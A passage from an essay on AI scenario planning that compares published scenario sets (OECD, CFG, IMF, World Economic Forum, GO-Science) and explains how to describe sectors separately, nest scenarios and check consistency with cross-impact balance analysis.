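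A sector version also describes one sector across several worlds, whereas a heterogeneous scenario has to describe several sectors in the same world. Versions written separately by each department may not fit together. For example, the health department could assume that redundant office workers will fill its care vacancies while the education department counts on the same people to become teachers. Each version would be reasonable separately, and the double counting would appear only when someone added up the workers.

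### Other exercises, compared by what varies inside each scenario

Several other organisations have published AI scenarios for roughly the same period. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, published five scenarios in *The future of AI*. At the IMF, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) reported on a scenario workshop in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) is aimed at companies. The most recent is Snyder's *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026). Snyder, a senior fellow at the Wharton business school, wrote it for business leaders in November 2026, after six months of often conflicting signals about AI.

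Snyder offers trajectories for business leaders to plan with. The other exercises differ in what they allow to vary inside a scenario.

| Exercise | Scenarios | What separates the scenarios | What varies inside a scenario | What has one value everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2026 | 5 | Six uncertainties, scored 1 to 5 | Sectors, in the narrative only | Adoption, labour displacement |
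| Hobbs and colleagues | 4, each with two variants | Speed of AI progress | Nine abilities of AI systems | Each ability's score, whatever the sector |
| CFG | 5, each with two endings | Speed of progress and concentration of development | Mainly AI developers and governments | Nine yes-or-no parameters |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | 2 | Speed and breadth of adoption | Sectors, countries and age groups | AI capability |
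| World Economic Forum | 4 | AI progress and workforce readiness | Firms, regions and occupations, in the narrative | Eight indicators, nearly all global |

The OECD scenarios focus on AI's abilities and cover little about its users. In them, progress in AI stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues score each case on nine indicators, such as language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The main scenarios assume that the abilities keep improving at their current relative speeds, and the variants relax this assumption. In "Progress Continues", physical manipulation and robotic intelligence both reach 3. In its variant "Digital-Only AI", they stay at 2, vision is one point lower, and the other six scores are the same as in the main scenario.

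This method adds variation with little effort, since changing three numbers and a paragraph of text produces a different future. It also suggests which sectors would have different outcomes. In Digital-Only AI, accountancy could change a great deal while construction changed very little. But planners would have to work out these differences themselves, and what AI can do is only one cause of adoption. A hospital and an insurer both do a lot of work with language, but the hospital faces stricter rules and so may adopt AI more slowly.

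AI has already overtaken the OECD's lowest scenario on one measure. In that scenario, where progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues estimate that in mid-2030 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert four hours. GO-Science reports that the best models could already do this with tasks of about 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. As low-capability scenarios are overtaken, more of the remaining uncertainty is about who uses AI and how.

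CFG began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. They include AI that speeds up AI research at least threefold, reliable guardrails against misuse, and a binding international safety agreement. CFG wanted the parameters to be as independent of one another as possible, so it dropped some that were "downstream" of others. It dropped rapid uptake because uptake depends on capability, competition and safety, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. CFG also chose not to explore changes in particular sectors in depth.

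Leaving adoption out of a scenario matters because capability does not determine adoption. Retailers and software firms have access to the same models, but software firms use them far more. CFG's measure of uptake, whether more than a billion people used AI every week, was also too coarse to show such gaps. According to GO-Science, ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025.

CFG's narratives contain some variation between organisations. In one ending of its "Plateau" scenario, hackers use openly available AI models to launch attacks on a huge scale. Retailers, logistics networks and local governments suffer most, and small firms pay the closed AI companies for protection. Because the attacks, the weak defences and the new market for security depend on one another, this is a small heterogeneous scenario, although CFG didn't set out to write one.

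### The IMF and World Economic Forum exercises

The IMF exercise is the only one of the five that defines a scenario partly by differences between sectors. In December 2025, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups. Each group discussed the effects of one of two scenarios, first with current policies and then with governments responding. Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and be able to do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s, much sooner than the median economic forecast. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies because they wanted participants to prepare for extreme events.

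Both scenarios have the same AI, so any difference between them comes from adoption. In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, AI spreads quickly through all sectors with few rules. In the "baseline diffusion" scenario, licensing and the cost of human supervision hold back AI in services, while safety standards and job protection hold back robots in mining, construction and factories. Countries also differ in their rules and readiness. GO-Science's 2026 set has no scenario like this, in which AI is very capable but adoption is patchy.

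The participants drew conclusions from the baseline that they could not have drawn from a single average. Growth diverged sharply between industries. Licences, unions and political protection kept many older workers in their jobs, so younger workers were more at risk. Workers who lost their jobs to automation might also move to countries that hadn't yet automated the same tasks, which is possible only if countries are at different stages of automation at the same time.

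In the IMF scenarios, Barhoumi and colleagues give no figures for individual sectors. They describe adoption across the whole service sector as "significant but not transformative", which groups law firms with hairdressers. The exercise also had one uneven world and one fairly uniform one, so participants couldn't compare different kinds of unevenness, such as a world where public services lead and one where they lag.

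The World Economic Forum's scenarios use a two-by-two matrix, which combines two critical uncertainties to get four scenarios. AI progress is either exponential or incremental, and workers' readiness for AI is either widespread or limited.

| | Widespread readiness | Limited readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

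For each scenario, the World Economic Forum uses arrows to show the direction of eight indicators, nearly all of them global, including unemployment (now 5%), labour productivity growth (1.5% a year) and the share of businesses scaling up AI agents (23%). In the narrative for Stalled Progress, gains go to the businesses and regions with AI expertise, and the result is "a bifurcated economy". A single arrow for productivity can't show that split. The wage polarisation indicator comes closest because it compares the earnings of the best-paid and worst-paid tenths of workers, but this ratio would rise whether the gap opened between sectors or between people in the same office.

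Many of the same people worked on these exercises, so the similarities between them are not independent confirmation. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios, and Hobbs also advised on the 2026 UK update. The economist Anton Korinek co-organised the IMF workshop and advised on the UK update. The Windfall Trust helped to design the IMF scenarios, and one of its experts advised GO-Science. CFG consulted the group behind AI 2027 and says that the UK's use of morphological analysis supported CFG's own choice of method.

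### Uneven adoption is not always slow adoption

In several of these exercises, unevenness appears mainly when AI spreads slowly. GO-Science includes unevenness in its definition of low adoption. The IMF's uneven scenario is also its slow one, and the World Economic Forum's scenario of a divided economy is called Stalled Progress. The main exception is Transformation Economy, which has fast adoption and sudden shifts in power.

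But faster adoption can widen the gaps. In the earlier example of a leading sector and a follower two years behind, the ratio of users to non-users tripled every year, and the gap peaked at 50 percentage points. If the ratio grew ninefold every year instead, with the follower still two years behind, the gap would peak at 80 points.

| Year | Leader | Follower, two years late | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
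| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 3 | 99% | 50% | 49 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 10 |

The gap now peaks at 80 points, although it closes sooner. This assumes the delay stays at two years. If whatever speeds up the leader also halves the delay, the gap peaks at 50 points again. Better models are easier to use, so they might shorten a delay caused by a lack of skills, but they would do less to shorten one caused by a licensing law.

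A planner therefore needs at least one scenario with fast, uneven adoption, as well as the slow, uneven one that most sets already contain. In the fast case, a government would have less time to respond, and the gap would be larger while it lasted.

### Two axes or many

The main criticism of the two-by-two matrix is that it varies only two uncertainties, so the writers have to make everything else that matters follow from them. In the World Economic Forum's Age of Displacement scenario, some governments and sectors try to regulate the mass use of AI but fail because of competition. The writers decided this outcome when they could have treated regulation as a separate uncertainty, and no cell in the matrix describes very fast AI progress in which medical licensing survives and rules in finance don't.

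Another problem is that the two axes may be linked, although GO-Science's glossary advises that they should be independent. Faster AI progress could make workers less ready, because their skills would go out of date sooner, or more ready, if AI turned out to be a good teacher. Some cells of the matrix would then be much more believable than others, but a reader could not tell this from four equal boxes. Wack objected to his French grid for a different reason, which was that it gave him obvious strategies.

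CFG chose morphological analysis partly because it can handle more than two axes. As axes are added, the number of pairs to check grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

| Set-up | Combinations | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes, two values (World Economic Forum) | 4 | 4 |
| Five axes, two values (GO-Science, 2023) | 32 | 40 |
| Nine parameters, two values (CFG) | 512 | 144 |
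| Six axes, five values (GO-Science's 2026 scale) | 15,625 | 375 |
| Adoption alone in ten sectors, five values | 9,765,625 | 1,125 |

A team of experts could check 375 pairs in a few days, but consistency checks seldom leave only a handful of combinations. In 2023, 13 of 32 combinations (41%) passed. If the same share passed at the 2026 scale, about 6,300 would remain. The real share would probably be lower, because more axes mean more pairs that can fail, but someone would still have to choose a few scenarios from a long list.

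That choice depends on judgement. CFG discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and it admits that people differ on plausibility and relevance. It left out, for example, worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought these worlds were possible but less useful to policymakers, and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Readers can therefore infer little from a missing scenario about whether that future could happen.

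Checking axes in pairs can also miss contradictions that involve more than two of them. CFG checked groups of three as well. For instance, it assumed that one developer can't be a year ahead of all its competitors while the US is less than a year ahead of China, unless an international agreement coordinates development. Any two of these conditions might be consistent with each other.

The last row of the table explains much of why exercises don't score sectors separately. Scoring adoption separately for ten sectors gives almost ten million combinations, even before adding capability or cooperation, which makes a morphological analysis unmanageable.

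### The case for a few contrasting worlds

There are good practical reasons to keep scenario sets small. CFG, like Shell before it, didn't want to overwhelm its readers, so it aimed for about ten scenarios and ended with five, each with two endings. A small set is also easier to share, and the UK's chief scientific adviser wants every department to use the same scenarios so that long-term plans are consistent across government. There has been regular demand for the 2023 set, which is some evidence that officials find the format usable, though not that it improved their decisions.

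Contrasting worlds are also useful for testing plans, because a plan that works in very different worlds will probably work in many of the worlds between them. The World Economic Forum looked for strategies that companies could follow in any of its four futures and found nine, including investment in data infrastructure and planning for skills.

A plan that works in scenarios where AI affects every sector alike can fail when sectors have different outcomes. Suppose unemployment is 4% and a government designs a support scheme that begins when it reaches 8%. If AI disrupts nothing, nobody needs the scheme. If AI disrupts every sector and a tenth of all workers lose their jobs and don't find new ones, unemployment rises to about 14% and the scheme begins. But if one sector with a tenth of all workers loses 30% of its jobs, and nobody who loses one finds another, unemployment rises to only about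 7%. The scheme never begins, although nearly a third of that sector's workers need help.

CFG built its scenarios from nine parameters. To keep the presentation simple, it plotted the scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. CFG warns that these axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate. The chart serves as an overview, and CFG provides more detail for readers who want it.

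The same compromise could keep differences between sectors. The arguments for small sets are against having too many scenarios, and each scenario in a set of five can still include variation. The IMF needed only two scenarios to include an uneven economy. GO-Science could split its adoption score into three, for digital-native firms, public services and everyone else. It would then have 15 adoption scores instead of five, and the narratives for Slow Burn and Open Frontier already contain most of the information needed to fill them in.

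## Describing sectors and organisations separately within one scenario

The easiest way to write a heterogeneous scenario is to start with a table that has a row for each sector or organisation and a column for each outcome variable. A planner chooses the sectors and organisations, then the variables and their possible levels, then fills in the table, and finally writes a story that explains the values and how they affect one another.

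Suppose a national government wants a scenario for 2030 to help it decide which workers to retrain and where to send its AI safety inspectors.

### Choosing the units

Two groups need separate rows only if a decision depends on the difference between them. Banks and insurers can share a row if the government expects them to lose about the same share of their jobs and to give AI about the same freedom, because it will then treat them alike. Software firms and AI developers both employ programmers, and official statistics may put them in one sector. But they need separate rows, because inspectors would go to the developers first. A fault in a developer's model can reach everyone who uses it, while a fault in a software firm's product reaches only that firm's customers.

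CFG applied a similar test to whole scenarios. When grouping the combinations that had passed its checks, its team asked whether changing one parameter altered a scenario's implications or only varied the same story slightly.

The rows can also be kinds of work instead of organisations. Radiology would be a good unit for describing what AI can do, because radiologists in different hospitals use similar AI tools. But governments fund and inspect hospitals, so a table of hospitals is easier for them to act on. Environmental researchers faced the same choice in southern Africa. *Sub-global Scenarios* (Lebel, Thongbai and colleagues, 2005) describes a set of linked studies there that used political borders for the whole region and river basins for the level below. A basin is the natural unit for a water shortage, but its edges seldom match those of any government that could deal with the shortage.

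The government in the example settles on software firms, hospitals, local government and AI developers.

### Choosing the variables and their levels

Five variables cover most of what this government needs: the AI capability available, adoption, the autonomy people allow AI, jobs, and serious failures. Capability can be stated once above the table, because the four units buy or build models of similar ability. The other four variables become columns, and each needs levels defined precisely enough that two people with the same facts would choose the same level.

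Adoption could be the share of work tasks in which AI does at least some of the work, with "low" meaning under 25%, "medium" 25% to 60% and "high" more than 60%. Autonomy could have three levels. At "drafts", a person approves everything AI produces. At "samples", AI acts and people check some of its work afterwards. At "alerts", AI acts and people step in only when a warning appears. Adoption and autonomy need separate columns because hospital staff could use AI all day and still approve everything it produces.

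Jobs can be measured as the percentage change in their number since 2026. A serious failure could be any AI error that injures someone, stops a service for more than a day, or wrongly denies someone money for more than a week.

### Filling in the table

The government first lists the conditions that all four units share. In this invented scenario, AI agents can do most office tasks that take a professional up to a week, four companies sell these agents to anyone at similar prices, and the law requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis.

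| Unit | Adoption | Autonomy allowed | Jobs since 2026 | Serious failures in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | High | Samples | −15% | 60 |
| Hospitals | Medium | Drafts | +4% | 25 |
| Local government | Low | Drafts | −2% | 10 |
| AI developers | High | Alerts | +25% | 2, both of which spread to customers |

Every value needs a reason that someone could dispute. Suppose hospital radiologists write 1,000 scan reports a day at ten minutes each, which takes 167 hours. If AI drafts the reports and a radiologist needs four minutes to check each one, the work takes 67 hours. A better model would barely reduce that time, because the law still requires a doctor to read every report. The number of radiologist jobs depends more on the law than on AI progress. Hospital employment grows overall in this scenario because an ageing population needs more nurses.

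The reasons also show where a row is too broad. For example, a hospital's billing office and its wards may need different autonomy values. If the government cares mainly about patient safety, it can record only the value for the wards, but if it plans to retrain billing clerks, it needs to split the row.

### Writing the story from several places

A table shows the situation at one date, so the scenario also needs a storyline. The most useful storylines follow the same event through several sectors or organisations.

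In March 2030, for example, one developer releases an update that sometimes misreads dates. Software firms install it that morning, notice the fault by evening and go back to the old version. One of these firms supplies a council's benefits system, and before it switches back, council staff who approve letters in batches send 3,000 people the wrong deadline. Many lose a month's payment before anyone finds the cause. The developer fixes the fault in six hours and records it as minor. Hospitals are unaffected because the regulator hasn't approved the new model and they are still using last year's.

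Unlike the table, the story shows that local government suffers most, and why. Councils have low adoption and their staff approve everything AI writes, but the fault arrives through a supplier and staff approve letters without reading them. An inspector who read only the adoption and autonomy columns would have left councils until last.

Whether an outcome is good can also depend on the unit being described. Lebel and colleagues report a local scenario from Portugal in which farmers abandon their terraces and move away, and oak forest replaces the fields. Local policymakers disliked this future, but it fits inside a global scenario of fast economic growth that national and international policymakers rated best for human well-being. In southern Africa, large parks and irrigation schemes that look like sensible development on a regional map could come as a shock to the people living there.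 In a story told only from the national level, both cases would count as progress.

### How the combinations multiply

Filling in one table takes little work, but considering every possible table before choosing a few takes much more. In 2023, the UK's five two-way uncertainties gave 32 combinations for one world. If each of four sectors can have its own value for each uncertainty, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million.

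If every condition can differ between sectors, most of the resulting combinations make no sense, such as AI being very capable for hospitals but weak for councils when both buy the same models. Planners can remove these combinations by nesting, which means setting some conditions once for everyone and describing the rest separately for each sector or organisation. In the UK's 2023 scenarios, for example, planners could share three of the five uncertainties and let the other two, use and safety, differ between sectors.

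| How planners set the five uncertainties | Calculation | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Once for the whole world | 2⁵ | 32 |
| Separately for each of four sectors | 2⁵ˣ⁴ | 1,048,576 |
| Three shared, two separate for each sector | 2³ × 2²ˣ⁴ | 2,048 |

Planners don't have to read all 2,048 combinations. If they choose three sets of shared conditions, and each of the four sector teams considers four local versions under each set, the teams consider 48 versions in total. If each team keeps one version per set, 12 short descriptions remain. The teams still have to check that their choices fit together and fit the shared conditions. Lebel and colleagues give the example of northern Thailand, which could hardly follow a strongly local path of development while the region around it globalised.

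### Nested scenarios in climate research

Climate researchers have years of experience with nesting. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five storylines of how population, economic growth, education and technology could develop this century, from a world that moves towards sustainability to one of rival regions. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) describes them at the level of large world regions so that other researchers can add detail. Many have done so, and *Emerging regional perspectives of global climate change scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,370 extensions.

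Some researchers extended the pathways by sector and others by place. *Projecting Drivers of Human Vulnerability under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* lists versions for health, water, fisheries and forestry, and for the Arctic, Tokyo, Scotland and the United States. A team can also nest scenarios more than once. *Participatory Scenario Design to Support Ex-ante Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services Assessments* starts from pathways for European farming and derives scenarios for four districts in Estonia, Germany, Switzerland and Austria.

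The shared conditions in a scenario can include differences between places. The fourth pathway, "A Road Divided", is about inequality. In *The SSP4* (2017), which modelled energy and land use under this pathway, high-income regions prospered and the differences between regions were stark. An AI scenario could similarly assume that, in every sector, only the largest organisations can afford the best models.

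Researchers disagree about how strictly a local version should follow the global one. Some treat the pathways as fixed limits and calculate what each would mean for something like crop yields in one country. Others treat them as a starting point that local people can change. Pedde and colleagues reviewed 155 regional studies, nearly all from 2014 to 2021, and found that about two-thirds belonged to a group that mainly used the pathways as fixed limits for numerical modelling. Outsiders, such as a regional water authority, took part in only seven of the studies in that group.

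Fixed limits make studies easy to compare, but they can produce what some critics call "downscaled mini-worlds", local copies of the global story with smaller numbers and the same assumptions. Pedde and colleagues point to work in finance which found that the pathways assume poorer economies will catch up with richer ones, and that this may hide near-term risks. AI scenarios could easily go wrong in the same way. If the shared conditions assume that slow sectors soon catch up with fast ones, every local version will treat the gap as a delay, and none will include a hospital whose progress is permanently limited.

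When local people can change the story, they may remove futures they dislike or doubt. In the German city of Flensburg, participants wanted "as little change as possible", so the researchers dropped the pathway of deepening inequality and used one closer to the present. In Hungary, participants doubted the pathway in which fossil fuels drive rapid growth. They may have been right, but disliking a future is poor evidence that it won't happen. Hospital managers who wrote their own AI scenarios might also choose the ones most like today.

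*Linking regional stakeholder scenarios and shared socioeconomic pathways* avoids part of this problem by holding the global pathway constant and describing several futures for West Africa within it. The paper reports that officials and companies in Burkina Faso used the regional futures to review the national plan for the rural sector, and that Ghana used them to review its livestock policy. The equivalent for AI would be to fix capability at one level and write three or four futures for hospitals. Any difference between them would then come from hospitals, regulators and patients, which a health department can influence much more than it can influence AI progress.

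### How tightly to link the levels

Between 2001 and 2005, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN study of how changes in nature affect people, tried to link scenarios at several levels. It had four global scenarios, along with 34 regional, national and local assessments according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. The organisers first planned to nest assessments inside one another in selected regions. According to the assessment's own account, they later switched to an open call for proposals, so local teams brought their own questions.

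Lebel and colleagues identify five ways to link local scenarios to global ones. They expect the one in the first row below to give the strongest link. The hospital examples are invented.

| How local scenarios use the global ones | What this could mean for AI in hospitals |
|---|---|
| Play out the same storylines locally | "AI transforms the economy" becomes "AI transforms hospitals" |
| Take global trends as limits and write new storylines | Capability and prices are given, but hospitals' response is open |
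| Build scenarios about local policy options | Planners compare licensing rules for medical AI in each global scenario |
| Borrow the underlying assumptions and worldviews | Public distrust of AI carries over, but the events don't |
| Develop local scenarios independently and compare them later | Hospital staff write their own set, then match it to the national one |

The last two were the most common. Only the southern African and Portuguese teams used more elaborate methods. The southern African team placed five local studies within two river-basin studies, and those within one study of the whole region. The local and basin studies each took their limits from the level above. The Portuguese team first wrote its own national scenarios, based on two axes. One axis, whether society prevents environmental problems or reacts to them, turned out to match an axis in the global set, so the team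 replaced its scenarios with Portuguese versions of the global ones, which let it reuse the global modelling.

Most of the other links were weak. Teams had too little time and money, some were unsure what kind of scenarios the organisers wanted, and their results were usually less elaborate than planned. The local studies also finished too late for the global team to use them. Few teams examined how events at one level could change another level and how those changes could then affect the first.

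*Linking Futures across Scales* (2007) warns that tightly coupled scenarios take a lot of time and money and often lose credibility at one or more levels. *Methods for Developing Multiscale Participatory Scenarios*, which draws on work in southern Africa and Europe, describes a trade-off between keeping scenarios consistent across levels and keeping them relevant to people at each one. Sometimes a link isn't worth making. A Swedish team studying floods, which had to compare higher dikes with new wetlands, judged that the local question mattered more than any global development.

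Lebel and colleagues doubt that anyone can write full scenarios for more than two or three levels. For AI, two levels would usually be enough. The first would be a short list of shared conditions, limited to what no sector can change for itself, such as what models can do, what they cost and which national laws apply. The second would have a row for each sector, which that sector's team could fill in with whatever it finds believable.

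In one respect, the missing feedback matters more for AI than for ecosystems, because AI developers supply the shared condition, capability, but are also a row in the table, with their customers in the other rows. Suppose software firms provide 60% of developers' revenue and hospitals 5%. If the hospital team decides that hospitals will buy almost nothing, developers are barely affected, but if the software team decides the same about software firms, developers may be unable to pay for the models that every other team has assumed. The planners then have to lower capability for everyone and ask each team to review its row. One round of this is probably enough, and planners can limit it to the few rows that provide most of the revenue.

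### A scenario set for one sector

ARL/CNI (2024), a joint project of the Association of Research Libraries and the Coalition for Networked Information, gives research libraries their own set of four scenarios for AI and research in 2035. ARL reports that more than 300 people contributed through focus groups, workshops and interviews. The two critical uncertainties behind the scenarios are whether the people who design AI anticipate what society needs, and how far society adopts AI and adapts to it. The scenarios are called Democratized and Socially Integrated AI, Consumer-Oriented AI, Laissez-Faire AI and Autonomous AI.

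Although the set covers a single sector, its Consumer-Oriented scenario is a good example of a heterogeneous one. It fits easily into rows.

| Unit | AI in 2035 | What happens to the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, social media and informal learning | Widespread and highly personalised | Companies earn good profits from low-risk products |
| Elite universities and their libraries | Advanced tools and expensive computing | Research concentrates here and in private laboratories |
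| Public institutions and community colleges | Little access to the best tools | They struggle for money and relevance |

A library director at a public university could use this version to decide whether to share computing costs with other libraries.

According to ARL, the published set also has an appendix table that compares areas such as learning, research and the role of libraries across the four scenarios. Each scenario comes with a short account of the working life of the same fictional research foundation director, Dr Alex Rutherford. Using one character makes the scenarios easy to compare, but shows each from only one position. Accounts of two librarians, one at an elite university and one at a community college, would show more about the Consumer-Oriented scenario.

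The library group also had to make its own assumptions about the wider world, because both of its uncertainties describe society as a whole. If a hospital association did the same with different assumptions, nobody could put hospitals and libraries in one table. The groups could still compare their scenarios with a national set afterwards. Autonomous AI, in which people do fewer research jobs and AI sometimes leads the work, is fairly close to GO-Science's Transformation Economy. Consumer-Oriented AI is harder to place because its public distrust resembles Slow Burn, but Slow Burn has the lowest adoption score, and people in the library scenario use AI heavily for entertainment. This mismatch suggests that consumer markets may need their own row in such a table.

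## Checking which combinations of outcomes can exist together

After each sector team has filled in its row, a planner has to check that all the rows could be true in the same world. Some conflicts are obvious, but others come from a chain of effects. For example, heavy use of AI by software firms might lead to accidents, and the government might respond by tightening liability rules (who pays when AI causes harm). Hospitals might then drop AI tools they had planned to use. A table that combined heavy use in software with loose rules and enthusiastic hospitals would miss these effects, even though each row looked plausible on its own.

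Cross-impact balance is a scoring method for finding combinations of outcomes that support one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published it in 2006. It is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* web page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute that developed the method.

### Scoring how outcomes affect one another

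The planner lists the factors that matter and gives each one a few possible states. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) gives the typical size as 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The effect of software firms on liability rules needs a separate score from the effect of the rules on software firms.

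A computer then goes through every combination. For each state, it adds up the scores coming from the states chosen for the other factors:

T(r) = Σ C(uᵢ → r)

Here uᵢ is the chosen state of factor i, C is the score for its effect on state r, and the sum runs over all the other factors. A combination passes if the total for every chosen state is at least as high as that of any other state of the same factor.

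The smallest useful example has three factors with two states each. Software firms and hospitals each use AI either deeply or shallowly, and liability rules are either strict or loose. The scores in this example are invented.

| Effect of | on hospitals: deep | on hospitals: shallow | on rules: strict | on rules: loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms: deep | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Software firms: shallow | −3 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
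| Rules: strict | −2 | +2 | | |
| Rules: loose | +2 | −2 | | |

Software firms that use AI deeply sell hospitals somewhat better tools, and their accidents push governments towards strict rules. If software firms barely use AI, hospitals have little to buy, which is why that score is as high as 3. Nothing in the example affects software firms, so both of their states always score zero, and this tie passes the check.

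Every score has an equal negative for the opposite state, so a chosen state passes whenever its own total is zero or more.

| Software firms | Hospitals | Rules | Total for the hospitals' state | Total for the rules' state | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Deep | Strict | 1 − 2 = −1 | +1 | No |
| Deep | Deep | Loose | 1 + 2 = +3 | −1 | No |
| Deep | Shallow | Strict | −1 + 2 = +1 | +1 | Yes |
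| Deep | Shallow | Loose | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 | No |
| Shallow | Deep | Strict | −3 − 2 = −5 | −1 | No |
| Shallow | Deep | Loose | −3 + 2 = −1 | +1 | No |
| Shallow | Shallow | Strict | 3 + 2 = +5 | −1 | No |
| Shallow | Shallow | Loose | 3 − 2 = +1 | +1 | Yes |

Two of the eight combinations pass the check. In one, software firms and hospitals both use AI shallowly under loose rules. The other is mixed: software firms use AI deeply, rules are strict and hospitals use it shallowly. Morphological analysis would probably keep all eight, because it removes only combinations that contradict themselves, and strict rules make deep use in hospitals harder but not impossible.

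Deep use in both sectors and loose rules, the combination an optimist might expect, cannot exist together because deep use in software firms pushes the rules towards strictness. Hospitals then go back to shallow use under the strict rules, which produces the mixed world of deep use in software firms, shallow use in hospitals and strict rules. All four combinations with deep use in software firms lead to this mixed world if the planner keeps changing whichever states fail the check.

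### When the mixed world disappears

Whether the mixed world survives depends on x, the strength with which strict rules hinder deep use in hospitals, which was 2 above. When software firms use AI deeply and rules are strict, the total for deep use in hospitals is 1 − x and the total for shallow use is x − 1. If x is more than 1, the mixed world survives. If x is exactly 1, the mixed world and a world with deep use in both sectors survive. If x is less than 1, deep use in both sectors replaces the mixed world, even though the rules are still strict. The shallow world survives in every case.

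A planner who wants to know whether software firms and hospitals will have different outcomes should spend most of the available time studying whether tighter liability law leads hospitals to drop AI tools. Evidence might come from counting how many hospitals dropped these tools in places where the law has already tightened.

The choice of rows can also change the result. Suppose the planner splits software firms into three rows, for games, business software and security, and gives each row the original scores. If all three use AI deeply, hospitals receive +3 towards deep use, which outweighs the −2 from strict rules. The mixed world is then ruled out, even though no one's judgements have changed. To avoid this, the planner has to divide the original scores among the three rows.

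Sometimes no combination of outcomes is consistent. Suppose strict rules also push software firms towards shallow use (+1 for shallow, -1 for deep), and loose rules push them towards deep use (+1 for deep, -1 for shallow). Deep use then leads to strict rules, strict rules to shallow use, shallow use to loose rules, and loose rules back to deep use. Cross-impact balance leaves cycles like this off its list of consistent scenarios. But the economy will still be in some state in 2030, so the planner would do better to describe the cycle than to report that no future is possible.

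### The scores are opinions

The main criticism of the method is that its numbers come mostly from people's judgement. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues collected researchers' comments from 13 reports on the method, including a warning that it gives subjective data "an air of rigour". They also quote Eric Kemp-Benedict, who pointed out in 2012 that the worldviews of the people filling in the table affect the results. He thought many foresight methods had this problem, but that the formal calculation in cross-impact balance could hide it. Even an agreed score may reflect a majority vote or the influence of the most powerful participants.

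Averaging experts' scores can hide disagreement about which worlds are possible. Suppose five experts estimate x, the strength with which strict rules hinder hospitals, as 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The average is 1.6, so the averaged table produces the mixed world. When each expert's table is calculated separately, three produce the mixed world and two produce deep use everywhere. If one of the experts who answered 3 had answered 0, the average would have been exactly 1 and both worlds would have passed the check.

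Weimer-Jehle's textbook on the method, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023), covers several ways to handle such disagreement. One is to evaluate each expert's table separately and keep the combinations that pass in at least a set number of them. With a threshold of two tables out of five, the planner would keep the mixed world, deep use everywhere, and the shallow world, which all five tables support. The textbook also lists as a limitation that the method studies people's mental models of reality, not reality itself.

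Still, opinions influence scenario workshops at least as much, and nobody writes them down there. With a table of scores, a critic who thinks a score is too high can change it and see the effect. The method also finds futures that workshops miss, and Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite three comparisons in which it did. One of them, Schweizer and Kriegler's *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012), used the method to score the consistency of the widely used emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Finding additional consistent futures shows that the experts' own beliefs allowed futures they hadn't thought of, but not that any of these futures is more likely to happen.

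The scoring is also slow. With 15 factors and three states each, experts have to fill in 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores, which would take more than 31 hours at a minute each. A computer can then check all 14 million combinations quickly. The scores also describe only pairs, so they don't easily capture cases where a third factor changes the relationship between two others. For example, strict liability might deter hospitals from using AI only if insurers refuse to cover AI errors. A planner could handle this by combining liability and insurance into one factor with four states.

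### Linking sectors and levels

Describing each sector separately makes the table of scores much larger. *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* (Schweizer and Kurniawan, 2016) modifies the method for climate research, where global, national and sector scenarios have to fit together. The "linked" version splits one large table into smaller ones, which works when most factors have no direct effect on one another.

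Suppose a scenario has three shared factors (what AI can do, what it costs and what national law allows) and five local factors for each of four sectors. Each of the 23 factors has three states, and the sectors affect one another only through the shared factors.

| | One large table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Scores to fill in | 4,554 | 1,854 |
| Combinations to check | About 94 billion | 26,244, then whether the results support the shared factors |

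This shortcut assumes that sectors have no direct effect on each other, so planners should look for important direct links before relying on it. In the three-factor example, software firms affect hospitals by selling them tools, and leaving out that link would change the result. Without it, strict rules with any effect above zero, however weak, would keep hospitals shallow.

Links between sectors can also push them in different directions.

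| Link | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Software firms sell AI tools to hospitals | Sectors become more alike |
| Revenue | Software firms' spending pays for models that hospitals also use | More alike |
| Labour | Redundant office workers accept lower pay in hospital administration, so hospitals have less reason to automate it | Less alike |
| Public reaction | An accident at a bank leads to a law on AI in all services | More alike if every sector can comply, less alike if only some can |

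Counterintuitively, automation in one sector can slow automation in another by making people cheaper to hire.

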